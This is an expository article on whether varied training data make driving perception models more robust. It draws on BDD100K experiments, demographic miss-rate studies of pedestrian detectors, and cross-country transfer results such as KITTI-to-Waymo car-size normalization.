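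The score rises by nearly half, although the dataset contains no new information about roads. Corrupted images can also raise the score if the network places them far apart in feature space. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it with a measure of quality.

The S-Score may have a similar weakness. Removing six frames with unique combinations of attributes from the 836-frame sample lowered the score slightly, so adding mislabelled frames might raise it. He and colleagues rely on human correction to prevent labelling errors and did not test how such errors affect the score. A coverage table is harder to inflate because a holiday photograph fits none of its cells, but 50 nearly identical images can still fill a cell.

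Variety in the training data can improve performance in new conditions when it matches the change in the test. In an experiment described by MIT News, networks trained on equal numbers of images recognised objects from unfamiliar viewpoints better when the training images showed more viewpoints. The variety did not match the change in the fog experiment by Mohamed and Huang, where training on five densities of artificial fog instead of one did not raise the detector's score in real fog.

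Even a strong link between a diversity score and accuracy would not prove that diversity caused the improvement. Su and colleagues point out that a score may also depend on other properties of the data that help a network. Another limitation is that the validation by He measured how much a network gained from more images of the same dataset, not how well it performed under a distribution shift. To test whether the S-Score predicts robustness, researchers would need to train the same detector on many sets of equal size with different scores, then compare its mAP50 in places or weather that none of those sets contained.

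## BDD100K tests of training sets equal in size but different in variety

Researchers can test whether variety itself helps by training the same detector on sets with equal numbers of images that differ in place or time of day. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) did this in *BDD100K* with the dataset that Mahin and colleagues later used for clear-weather training.

### What BDD100K contains

Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the BDD100K videos through Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The dataset has 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. For object detection, annotators labelled only the frame at the tenth second of each clip. This gives far more variety than labelling every frame of fewer clips. In 15 seconds of driving, or 150 frames, a car typically passes at most one city block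 of new scenery, according to *Toward Scalable, Flexible Scene Flow for Point Clouds* (2025).

Each image has tags for the weather, the time of day and the type of scene, such as city street, residential area or highway. The training set has 36,728 daytime images, 27,961 night images and 5,027 from dawn or dusk, according to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026). Weather is much less balanced. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts 12,454 clear daytime training images, 7,551 overcast, 2,862 snowy and 2,522 rainy, but only 48 foggy. A random sample of 30,000 training images would include about 20 foggy daytime scenes, so BDD100K is well suited to comparing day with night but not to testing whether real fog images help.

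### Five training sets of 30,000 images

Yu and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on each of five sets of 30,000 images: city streets, other scenes, daytime, other times of day, and images chosen at random. The table gives the stricter average-precision score, with mAP50 in brackets, both as percentages. Each column is a different test set.

| Training images | City streets | Other scenes | Daytime | Other times | All |
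|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 29.5 (55.3) | 26.5 (49.3) | – | – | 28.8 (54.1) |
| Other scenes | 24.9 (48.6) | 24.3 (46.0) | – | – | 24.9 (48.3) |
| Daytime | – | – | 30.6 (56.0) | 23.6 (46.1) | 28.1 (52.8) |
| Other times | – | – | 25.9 (49.6) | 25.3 (49.9) | 25.6 (49.8) |
| Random | 28.7 (54.5) | 26.6 (49.8) | 29.5 (55.0) | 26.0 (50.9) | 28.3 |

The paper's appendix gives 28.7 instead of 28.3 for the random set on all images. That row is probably a copying error because it repeats the city-street results exactly, so the table above leaves out the row's mAP50.

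The model trained on the random set scored 1.1 points lower by day and 2.4 points higher at other times than the model trained on the daytime set. Because the two sets are the same size, the gain can't come from extra images. Many datasets don't allow this comparison because their size and variety increase together. For example, the driving videos collected for *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) run 374 times as long as those in nuScenes and cover at least 40 countries instead of two. If a model improved after training on them, nobody could tell whether the extra footage or the greater variety was responsible.

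The random set also scored slightly higher on images from other times of day than the set made up entirely of such images (26.0 against 25.3), although probably less than half of the random set came from those times. Daytime images may therefore help a detector at night. But the paper gives one score per training set and no margin of error, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance.

### Objects per image and the difficulty of night

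Training sets with equal numbers of images can contain different numbers of labelled objects. The detector trained on city streets beat the one trained on other scenes, 26.5 to 24.3, even when both were tested on those other scenes, so a closer match between training and test images can't explain its advantage. A likely reason is that city streets contain more cars and people than empty highways, which gave the city detector more labelled objects to learn from. Yu and colleagues note that scenes such as highways lower BDD100K's average to 1.2 people per image, compared with 7.0 in a dataset recorded in cities. A stricter experiment would also match the number of labelled objects in each class, which would be a fairer comparison for a developer who pays annotators by the box.

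The test images differ in difficulty too. The detector trained on daytime images scored 7.0 points lower at other times than by day. Training on images from those other times instead raised the lower score by only 1.7 points, and training on the random set raised it by 2.4. Most of the gap remained, probably because objects are harder to detect in the dark. Even the detector trained without daytime images scored slightly higher by day than at the times it was trained on. Comparing scores across columns of the table therefore mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the test images, which is the same for every detector within a column.

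### Day and night training with newer detectors

Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, ran a similar experiment on BDD100K with YOLO detectors. They trained each detector on 25,174 daytime images, on 25,174 night images, or on both sets together. These are the mAP50 scores, as percentages, for two of the eight versions they tested:

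| Detector | Training images | Day | Night | Dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | Day | 46.53 | 34.92 | 45.00 |
| | Night | 32.62 | 43.20 | 34.62 |
| | Both | 46.39 | 45.80 | 45.87 |
| YOLOv9-E | Day | 59.48 | 51.23 | 60.50 |
| | Night | 50.28 | 53.35 | 51.59 |
| | Both | 59.16 | 56.02 | 59.04 |

Adding the night images to the daytime set doubled its size but changed the daytime score by less than 0.7 points in all eight versions. It raised the nighttime score by 4.7 to 10.9 points. More images therefore helped mainly when they showed the condition being tested.

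Adding the daytime images to the night set, by contrast, raised the night score by 2.1 to 4.0 points in all eight versions, which fits the small advantage of Yu's random set. But the combined set has twice as many images, so the gain could come from quantity, variety or both. The same problem affects the dawn and dusk results, where the combined set beat the daytime set in seven of the eight versions. A mixed set of 25,174 images would have separated the effects of quantity and variety, but Pavlitska and colleagues were studying ways to combine detectors and did not include one.

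### Whether data or training method explains robustness

How a model learns can also make it more robust. CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12. CLIP trained on far more images, from different sources, and learned from captions instead of class labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these differences explained CLIP's smaller loss.

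A model that is better at everything will usually do better under a distribution shift as well. To allow for this, the researchers used a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. If models that score 70% on ImageNet usually score 58% on the shifted test, a new model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 64% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

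Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with these captions and others with class labels instead. The two kinds of network were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP, so captions alone did not explain CLIP's advantage.

They then used 14.8 million photographs from Flickr, a set on which CLIP's training method produces robust models. One network first learned from the images alone, then was trained on 1.7 million of them with class labels found by matching words in the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

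The number of images did not explain the difference either. Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which randomly removing training images changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse.

The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters more than the training method. The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker, because the researchers did not measure diversity. The Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet in many ways, and they may just look more like the images in the shifted tests.

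### Recent comparisons on driving data

Kang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDeDup*, tested whether removing repetitive images does less harm than removing images at random. Their method groups similar images, removes near-duplicates and trains a detector on the rest. If the detector does worse on a group's removed images than on those it kept, the method restores some of them and removes more from other groups. These are the mean average precision scores on nuScenes, averaged over three training runs:

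| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| All 28,000 | 0.3759 |
| 19,600 chosen at random | 0.3663 |
| 19,600 left after removing visual near-duplicates | 0.3709 |
| 19,600 chosen by AdaDeDup | 0.3728 |

Removing visual near-duplicates is a cleaner test of variety than AdaDeDup, which also favours images that are difficult for the detector. Removing near-duplicates avoided nearly half of the loss caused by random removal, and AdaDeDup avoided about two-thirds. The differences are small but larger than the variation between runs. On the Waymo Open Dataset, training on the 60% of images chosen by AdaDeDup worked about as well as training on a random 80%.

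These tests measure efficiency, not robustness, because the training and test images come from the same dataset and may even come from the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that 6,769 of 7,941 scenes used to test driving systems lay within 5 metres of a training scene facing nearly the same way. For systems that use sensor data, the advantage of having trained at a place was largest within 2 metres of it and disappeared beyond 5 metres.

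More data still helps when the kind of data stays the same. When Mohamed and Huang increased their clear-weather Waymo training set tenfold, to 270,000 images, average precision on clear images rose from 0.352 to 0.426 for vehicles, from 0.303 to 0.349 for pedestrians and from 0.151 to 0.230 for cyclists. A larger sample also tends to include more rare situations, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of quantity.

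Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that a small change in the mixture can have a large effect. They trained a system to plan a car's path from about 2 million recorded examples. Keeping the total fixed, they increased the number of examples of two rare situations:

| Situation | Examples | Average error in the planned path |
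|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes on a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road or highway | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The largest increase cut the error by about a third for lane changes and a quarter for joining a main road. Across all situations, Zheng and colleagues found that error is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, cutting the average error by a third would take more than eight times as much data. For lane changes, about 17,000 examples, less than 1% of the total, were enough to achieve a cut of about that size. The paper does not report how the error changed in the other 21 situations, though replacing so few examples probably did little harm.

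Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, compared a model trained on 63,000 driving scenarios from one dataset with a model trained on 63,000 from two. The model trained on both datasets had a lower prediction error on new scenarios, 0.228 against 0.273. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because the mixed training set included data from the same source as the test set. Each model's error is also measured in its own internal features, so the two figures may not be on the same scale.

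### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose a developer can afford to label 10,000 images. Model A trains only on daytime images and scores 0.60 by day and 0.30 at night. Model B trains on a mixture and scores 0.57 and 0.45. If 80% of driving takes place by day, the weighted averages are:

Model A: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.540

Model B: 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.546

The averages are almost equal, although Model B's night score is 50% higher. If 90% of the driving were by day, Model A would score higher, 0.570 to 0.558, without any change in either model. A real example comes from Yu's results, where the daytime and random sets scored 28.1 and 28.3 on all validation images, even though the random set scored 2.4 points higher outside daytime. Developers therefore need to report scores for each condition.

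The condition with the lowest score is not always the best place to spend the budget, because more labels can't help where the camera records too little. What matters is how much the next image would improve the score. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimate this by dividing the available data into groups and training on small additions from each. They then fit a curve to each group's results:

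gain from n examples = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the largest gain the group can provide, and τ determines how quickly the gain levels off. The method repeatedly adds an example from whichever group has the largest predicted gain. In tests on driving systems, it matched other selection methods while using up to 80% less data.

In the invented example, suppose that night images could raise the night score by at most 0.10, with τ = 4,000, and day images could raise the day score by at most 0.02, with τ = 5,000. If day and night count equally, the developer should label about 7,300 night images before any more day images. If they are weighted by their share of driving, 80% day and 20% night, that number falls to about 1,800. Choosing the weights is a safety decision, which the formula doesn't settle, and a developer who weights conditions only by mileage may neglect the dangerous ones.

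The method also assumes that each group improves the score independently of the others. This seems not to hold for BDD100K, where adding daytime images to a night set improved detection at night. A developer could check for such effects by including a few mixed sets in the small training runs.

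## Whether detectors miss some pedestrians more often than others

A detector can score well on pedestrians overall and still miss one group much more often than another, because the largest group dominates the average. To test whether a dataset's social diversity affects safety, researchers label the people in road photographs by group and compare miss rates:

miss rate = people in the group that the detector misses / all labelled people in the group

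### Skin tone in BDD100K

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran an early test of this kind. They cropped people from BDD100K photographs and asked three online workers to label each person's skin as lighter or darker, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which rates how easily skin sunburns. Labels for small figures were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. In the training set, at least two workers agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 of 4,979 such people. The researchers labelled the test images themselves, identifying 387 people as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned.

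They tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and the related Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO. These are the average precision scores:

| Overlap needed (IoU) | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |

The detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This is less dangerous than missing them, though a badly placed box could make a car's estimate of where someone is less accurate.

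Leaving out partly hidden people widened the gap at the stricter threshold from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion does not explain it. At night, a detector trained on BDD100K scored higher on darker-skinned people (53.2%) than on lighter-skinned people (41.7%), but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people.

### A larger study and its revision

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested four general-purpose detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators judged sex and age group from appearance, labelling only people at least 50 pixels high with little or nothing in front of them. An arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, 591 were children. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson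 and colleagues, so the two studies' findings on skin tone are not independent.

The first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. This figure spread widely through King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which attributed the gap to training sets with too few darker-skinned people. But nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, while the other six had an average gap of 0.2 points.

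The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports balanced results for skin tone overall. The miss rates of YOLOX and RetinaNet for darker-skinned people, both 38.8% in the first version, are now between 2% and 5% at every level of image contrast. The original figures were therefore probably a measurement error. These are the revised miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

| Group | Dry weather | Rain |
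|---|---|---|
| Male | 16.7% | 27.9% |
| Female | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Adults | 17.9% | 29.1% |
| Children | 39.2% | 50.6% |
| Lighter skin | 25.5% | 45.7% |
| Darker skin | 25.9% | 44.9% |

The miss rates by skin tone are higher than those for adults and for either sex because they come only from BDD100K, where the pedestrian-specific detectors did badly.

The detectors still missed children more often than adults after the revision. In a check that used all the children and a random 80% of the adults, they missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.6% of adults. Faster R-CNN was one of the most accurate detectors. Its gap of about 21 points was close to the average, but it missed children five times as often as adults (26.1% against 5.2%).

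Darkness raised miss rates for everyone. The revised paper reports that detectors missed female pedestrians significantly more often at night, and that the gaps for age, sex and skin tone were smaller by day. In the first version, the difference between the sexes was 0.1 percentage points by day and 3.5 at night. Differences in height, distance or clothing might explain the difference between the sexes. The age gap was 22 points by day and 27 at night, but only 71 children appeared in the night images, so one detector's miss rate for them is uncertain by about 11 points either way. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the age gap widens in the dark.

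### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a detector misses 10% of 400 adults and 15% of 40 children. The difference is 5 points, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.058

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −6 to +16 points. The detector might miss children slightly less often than adults, or far more often. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 children, so testing 40,000 adults instead of 400 would hardly narrow the interval.

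With ten adults for every child and the same miss rates, the developer would need about 210 children to narrow the interval to 5 points either side. Even then, the test would detect a real 5-point gap only about half the time. The developer would need about 430 children and 4,300 adults for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Ruling out a gap takes more people than finding one, and the developer must first decide how large a gap would matter. If the detector misses about 10% of both groups, ruling out a gap of more than 2 percentage points takes about 950 children and 9,500 adults. All these figures assume independent observations, so fifty video frames of the same child provide much less evidence than frames of fifty different children.

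Li and colleagues' rain results show how a small sample can hide a gap. The percentages imply that the rainy images contained only 20 children. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, and the researchers suggest that rain may reduce bias slightly. But for one of the three, PRNet, the gap was slightly larger in rain (21.7 points) than in dry weather (20.4), and it lost significance because there were so few children.

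The sample of 789 darker-skinned and 2,724 lighter-skinned people is large enough to rule out a big gap in detection, but not a small one. If a detector misses about 30% of people, the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups' miss rates is nearly 4 percentage points either way. Wilson and colleagues used a more cautious formula and estimated that confirming a 5-point gap in average precision would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

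In a very large sample, a difference of half a point can be statistically significant without mattering much. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, therefore also reports the size of each effect.

### Telling the causes apart

Children's small size is the most obvious explanation for the age gap. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have smaller bounding boxes, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, a 2019 study, suggests that children's more varied postures may also matter.

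A better test would compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height in pixels. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall and 30 metres away is about 58 pixels high, while a child 1.15 metres tall at the same distance is about 38. The child would have to be about 20 metres away to appear as tall as the adult. If the gap disappeared at equal pixel height, size would explain it, and a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra photographs of children.

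The gap would still exist on the road, where a car needs to detect a child as far away as an adult. Li and colleagues' 50-pixel limit may even make the gap look smaller than it is. With this camera, the limit would include the adult up to 35 metres away but the child only up to 23 metres, so the children in the test would be closer on average than the adults.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar check for posture and occlusion. They tested eight detectors, discarding boxes with a confidence below 0.25. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head. Detectors also missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than people who appeared to be walking. They missed people seen from the side, who may be crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people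 seen from behind. All of these gaps had the same direction among people more than 110 pixels high, so small size does not explain them.

The size of the gap also depends on the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 widened YOLOv12-X's gap between pedestrians with closed legs and those with open legs from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Two studies that use different thresholds can therefore report different gaps for the same detector.

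The effect of low contrast is harder to assess. Li and colleagues found no steady link between contrast and the skin-tone gap, but they measured contrast over the whole image, which can be high even when a person in a dark coat stands against a dark wall. A more direct test would measure the contrast between each person and the pixels around them. Clothing would probably matter more than skin in that test, because it covers most of the body.

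Labelling errors can hide a gap in miss rates between groups or create one. If annotators mistake 2% of 400 adults for children, they add 8 adults to a group of 40 children, which shrinks the measured gap by about a sixth. Discarding people whose group is unclear can also bias the result. Nearly 30% of the large figures in the BDD100K training set had no agreed skin tone, and these may include many of the people who are hardest to see.

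Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from their test set and found that the age gap remained, so the gap does not depend on the test having many more adults than children. They did not change the detectors' training data, which researchers would need to do to find out whether too few training examples cause the gap.

### Whether more examples or more weight closed a gap

Wilson and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN with extra weight on errors involving darker-skinned people. When they tripled this weight, average precision at the 0.75 threshold rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change small enough to be due to variation between training runs.

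Training on general pedestrian data can narrow one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between pedestrians with closed and open legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5.

Showing a network the rare group more often can also make it less accurate on the common one. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), a study of age estimation rather than pedestrian detection, sampling children ten times as often worsened the estimates for adults faster than it improved those for children. The researchers abandoned this and trained a separate model for children.

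Some driving benchmarks merge groups of pedestrians, which hides differences in how well detectors find them. According to *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), the nuScenes benchmark counts children and adults together as pedestrians, so adults dominate the score. When the researchers separated the classes and retrained detectors in the usual way, average precision for children was 0.1%. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) raised it to 32.1% by combining a lidar detector with a camera detector. Three other methods reached at most 6.0%. These scores count a child labelled as an adult as an error, even though the car would still have detected a person.

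### Wheelchair users and people with canes

There is much less evidence on disabled pedestrians. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau note in *PMMA* (2026) that KITTI, nuScenes, Cityscapes and other widely used driving datasets do not separate pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for mobility-aid users without adding labels. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset with more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, but all the images were taken indoors.

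Liu and colleagues recorded about 28,000 images outdoors and trained seven detectors on them. At the 0.50 threshold, YOLOX, which scored best overall, had an average precision of 88.9% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66.2% for pedestrians without aids and 16.2% for people with canes. Wheelchairs have a distinctive shape, while canes are thin, and the detectors often labelled cane users as pedestrians without aids. For a car that only needs to avoid people, mislabelling a cane user is much less serious than failing to detect one.

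The results show that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users from labelled examples, but they don't show how often a car would miss one. Graduate students played all the roles, using three wheelchairs in one car park on a single day, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole. Wheelchairs in everyday use vary much more. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 test images to represent some of that variety. They found that classifiers did well on clear images but became less accurate under strong blur. These classifiers were meant to identify the type of wheelchair so that vehicles can accommodate it, not to detect wheelchair users on the road.

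### Research models and the software in cars

All these tests used research models, and the software in cars may behave differently. Carmakers have private training data, and their systems can combine successive video frames, several cameras and sometimes radar or lidar. A system that misses a child in one frame may detect the child in the next.

Jie Zhang, one of the researchers who worked with Li, replied in King's College London's statement that carmakers do not publish details of their detectors but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same biases. The open-source driving platform Apollo offers a model based on YOLOX, which gives some support to the claim that carmakers build on such systems. But a gap in those systems may not remain after a company adds its own training and extra sensors, and the skin-tone gap that Zhang cited did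 not remain after the study was revised.

The argument is stronger for children, because all eight detectors missed them more often than they missed adults, and a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance on any camera. Commercial systems plausibly miss children more often too, but the size of the gap is unknown. To measure it, carmakers or regulators would have to test complete systems and publish miss rates by group and distance, along with the number of different people used to calculate each rate.

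## Taking a perception model from one country to another

Carmakers sell the same cars in many countries, so a perception model trained on one country's roads may have to work on another's. Culture affects recognition only where it changes what the camera records. About 1.19 million people die on the roads each year, 92% of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* Most of the datasets described so far, however, come from Europe and the United States.

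### Four differences a camera can see

Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, introduced the India Driving Dataset, 10,004 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Their comparison with German street scenes illustrates most of the ways in which images can change at a border:

- Some objects have no label in the training set. A detector can't name an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi, if its training labels don't include one. IDD added labels for auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards.
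- Familiar classes look different. Cars on Indian roads span a wider range of ages and show more wear, and average car size differs between Germany and the United States.
- Objects appear in different numbers and places. Motorcycles are far more common in India and often carry several people. Pedestrians cross at arbitrary points, and the edge of the road may fade into mud that a car can partly drive on.
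- Signs and road markings differ. A yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States, but in Germany yellow lines are temporary markings that override the white ones. Training data for markings can be very local. According to *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), all 133,235 labelled images in CULane, a large lane dataset, come from Beijing.

### Results between German and Indian roads

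Varma and colleagues trained the same pixel-labelling network separately on IDD and Cityscapes, then tested each version on both datasets. These scores are IoU percentages, and the average covers 16 classes that the datasets share.

| Class | Cityscapes training, Indian test | Indian training, Indian test | Indian training, Cityscapes test | Cityscapes training, Cityscapes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
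| Average | 34 | 70 | 49 | 76 |
| People | 30 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| Cars | 58 | 89 | 85 | 94 |
| Motorcycles | 47 | 80 | 34 | 60 |
| Buses | 19 | 78 | 17 | 78 |
| Trucks | 30 | 79 | 16 | 56 |
| Traffic signs | 19 | 60 | 25 | 77 |
| Traffic lights | 8 | 38 | 21 | 67 |

On Indian roads, the network trained on Cityscapes scored 36 points below the one trained on IDD. On German roads, the IDD network scored 27 points below the Cityscapes one. The gap between the two directions was largest for people, with the IDD network falling 7 points short in Germany and the Cityscapes network 43 points short in India. This fits the idea that varied training data transfer better, but IDD also has about twice as many finely labelled images as Cityscapes.

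IDD contains many more bus pixels than Cityscapes, yet the network trained on IDD scored only 17 on Cityscapes buses. The buses in the two datasets may look too different, or the annotators may have distinguished buses from other large vehicles differently. Each network also did poorly on traffic signs and lights in the other dataset. The network trained on IDD often confused signs with billboards even when tested on IDD.

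In the same experiment, a network trained on BDD100K averaged 32 on Indian images but scored exactly zero for sidewalks, walls, fences, signs and lights. On American images, it scored 52 for signs and 58 for lights. Zeros in so many classes may come from a mismatch between the two sets of labels, so the average of 32 is weak evidence about the roads themselves.

### How car size caused errors in 3D detection

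IDD shows how much accuracy a network can lose abroad, but not which difference causes the loss. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) isolated one cause in three-dimensional detection, which draws a 3D box around each car. Their detectors used lidar, which records points only on the side of a car facing the sensor. The detectors must therefore use the cars in their training data to estimate how far each new car extends out of sight.

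The researchers compared KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, with four other datasets: Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft from Palo Alto, and Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A detection counted as correct if the IoU of the predicted and true boxes, now measured by volume, was above 0.70.

The average labelled car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, a volume of 9.6 cubic metres. In Waymo it is 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres, or 18.1 cubic metres. If a detector places a KITTI-sized box exactly inside the box of an average Waymo car, the IoU is 9.6 / 18.1, or 0.53, which is too low to pass the test even though the detector has found the car.

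Two checks confirmed that car size was the main problem. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required IoU to 0.4 or less, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on KITTI. They also resized each predicted box to the car's true size without moving or turning it. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's average precision on Waymo from 12.3% to 63.0%, close to the 67.9% of a detector trained on Waymo.

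Their correction, statistical normalization, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average car size in the training data from the average in the new place.
2. Add the difference to every labelled car box in the training scenes.
3. Stretch or shrink the lidar points inside each box to fit it.
4. Train the existing detector further on the altered scenes.

The method needs no labelled scenes from the new place. The table shows average precision, as a percentage, for a detector trained on KITTI and tested on cars that are up to 70 metres away and not heavily hidden. "Ten local scenes" means the researchers trained the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset.

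| Test set | No correction | Corrected with the dataset's average size | Corrected with car sales figures | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| nuScenes | 8.3 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 53.1 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.3 | 49.4 | 22.9 | 55.3 | 67.9 |

The correction closed 61% to 73% of the gap to a locally trained detector when it used the new dataset's own averages. But those averages came from labelled boxes, which a company entering a new country would not have. The correction closed only 19% to 44% of the gap when it used German and American sales figures instead. Wang and colleagues call these results slightly worse, which understates the difference on Waymo.

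According to the sales figures, American cars are about 0.15 metres wider than German ones, but Waymo's boxes are 0.49 metres wider than KITTI's. Part of the apparent difference between countries may therefore come from labelling. Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as cars. Argoverse labels the Ford F-Series, a large pickup, as a car, while nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks.

An even simpler correction, which adds the size difference to the detector's predicted box sizes, lowered the score on three of the four datasets. The detector already predicts somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full difference can overcorrect.

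Accuracy also fell between American datasets. A detector trained on Argoverse scored 35.1% on Waymo, about half the local score. The datasets' sensors also differ, and Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes. The size correction lowered the score in eight of the twelve pairings without KITTI, by up to 3.2 points.

The finding applies most directly to detecting cars in three dimensions. It applies less directly to pedestrians, whose average sizes differ much less between the datasets, and to detectors that only draw boxes on photographs, since they don't have to estimate a car's hidden length.

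### Newer tests in India and elsewhere

Two recent studies tested detectors on images from Bengaluru's street cameras. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) compared training on local images with training on COCO. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of nearly 46,000 images and compared it with two other traffic-camera datasets. The scores below are average precision on the stricter measure for versions of the RT-DETR detector. Each row covers only the classes that both datasets label.

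| Other training set | Shared classes | Trained on the other set | Trained in Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | Cars, buses, trucks | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| UA-DETRAC, Chinese highways | Cars, buses, vans | 0.336 | 0.838 |
| TrafficCAM, Indian streets | Five, including auto-rickshaws | 0.474 | 0.798 |

The first two rows contain only familiar classes, so missing labels can't explain those gaps. But the TrafficCAM row shows that Indian training data are not enough on their own. TrafficCAM has only about 4,300 labelled images, which show few distinct camera views. Its training images had a Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of 70.6, compared with 225.7 for BMD-45. UA-DETRAC has 1.2 million boxes, but they show only about 8,200 vehicles, each labelled many times as it moves through the video.

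The Bengaluru scores may overstate accuracy. The training and test images come from the same network of cameras, and volunteers made the labels by correcting an RT-DETR detector's predictions, which may make the labels easier for a detector of the same type to reproduce. The cameras also point down from poles, so the scores don't show how much accuracy a model using a car's camera would lose.

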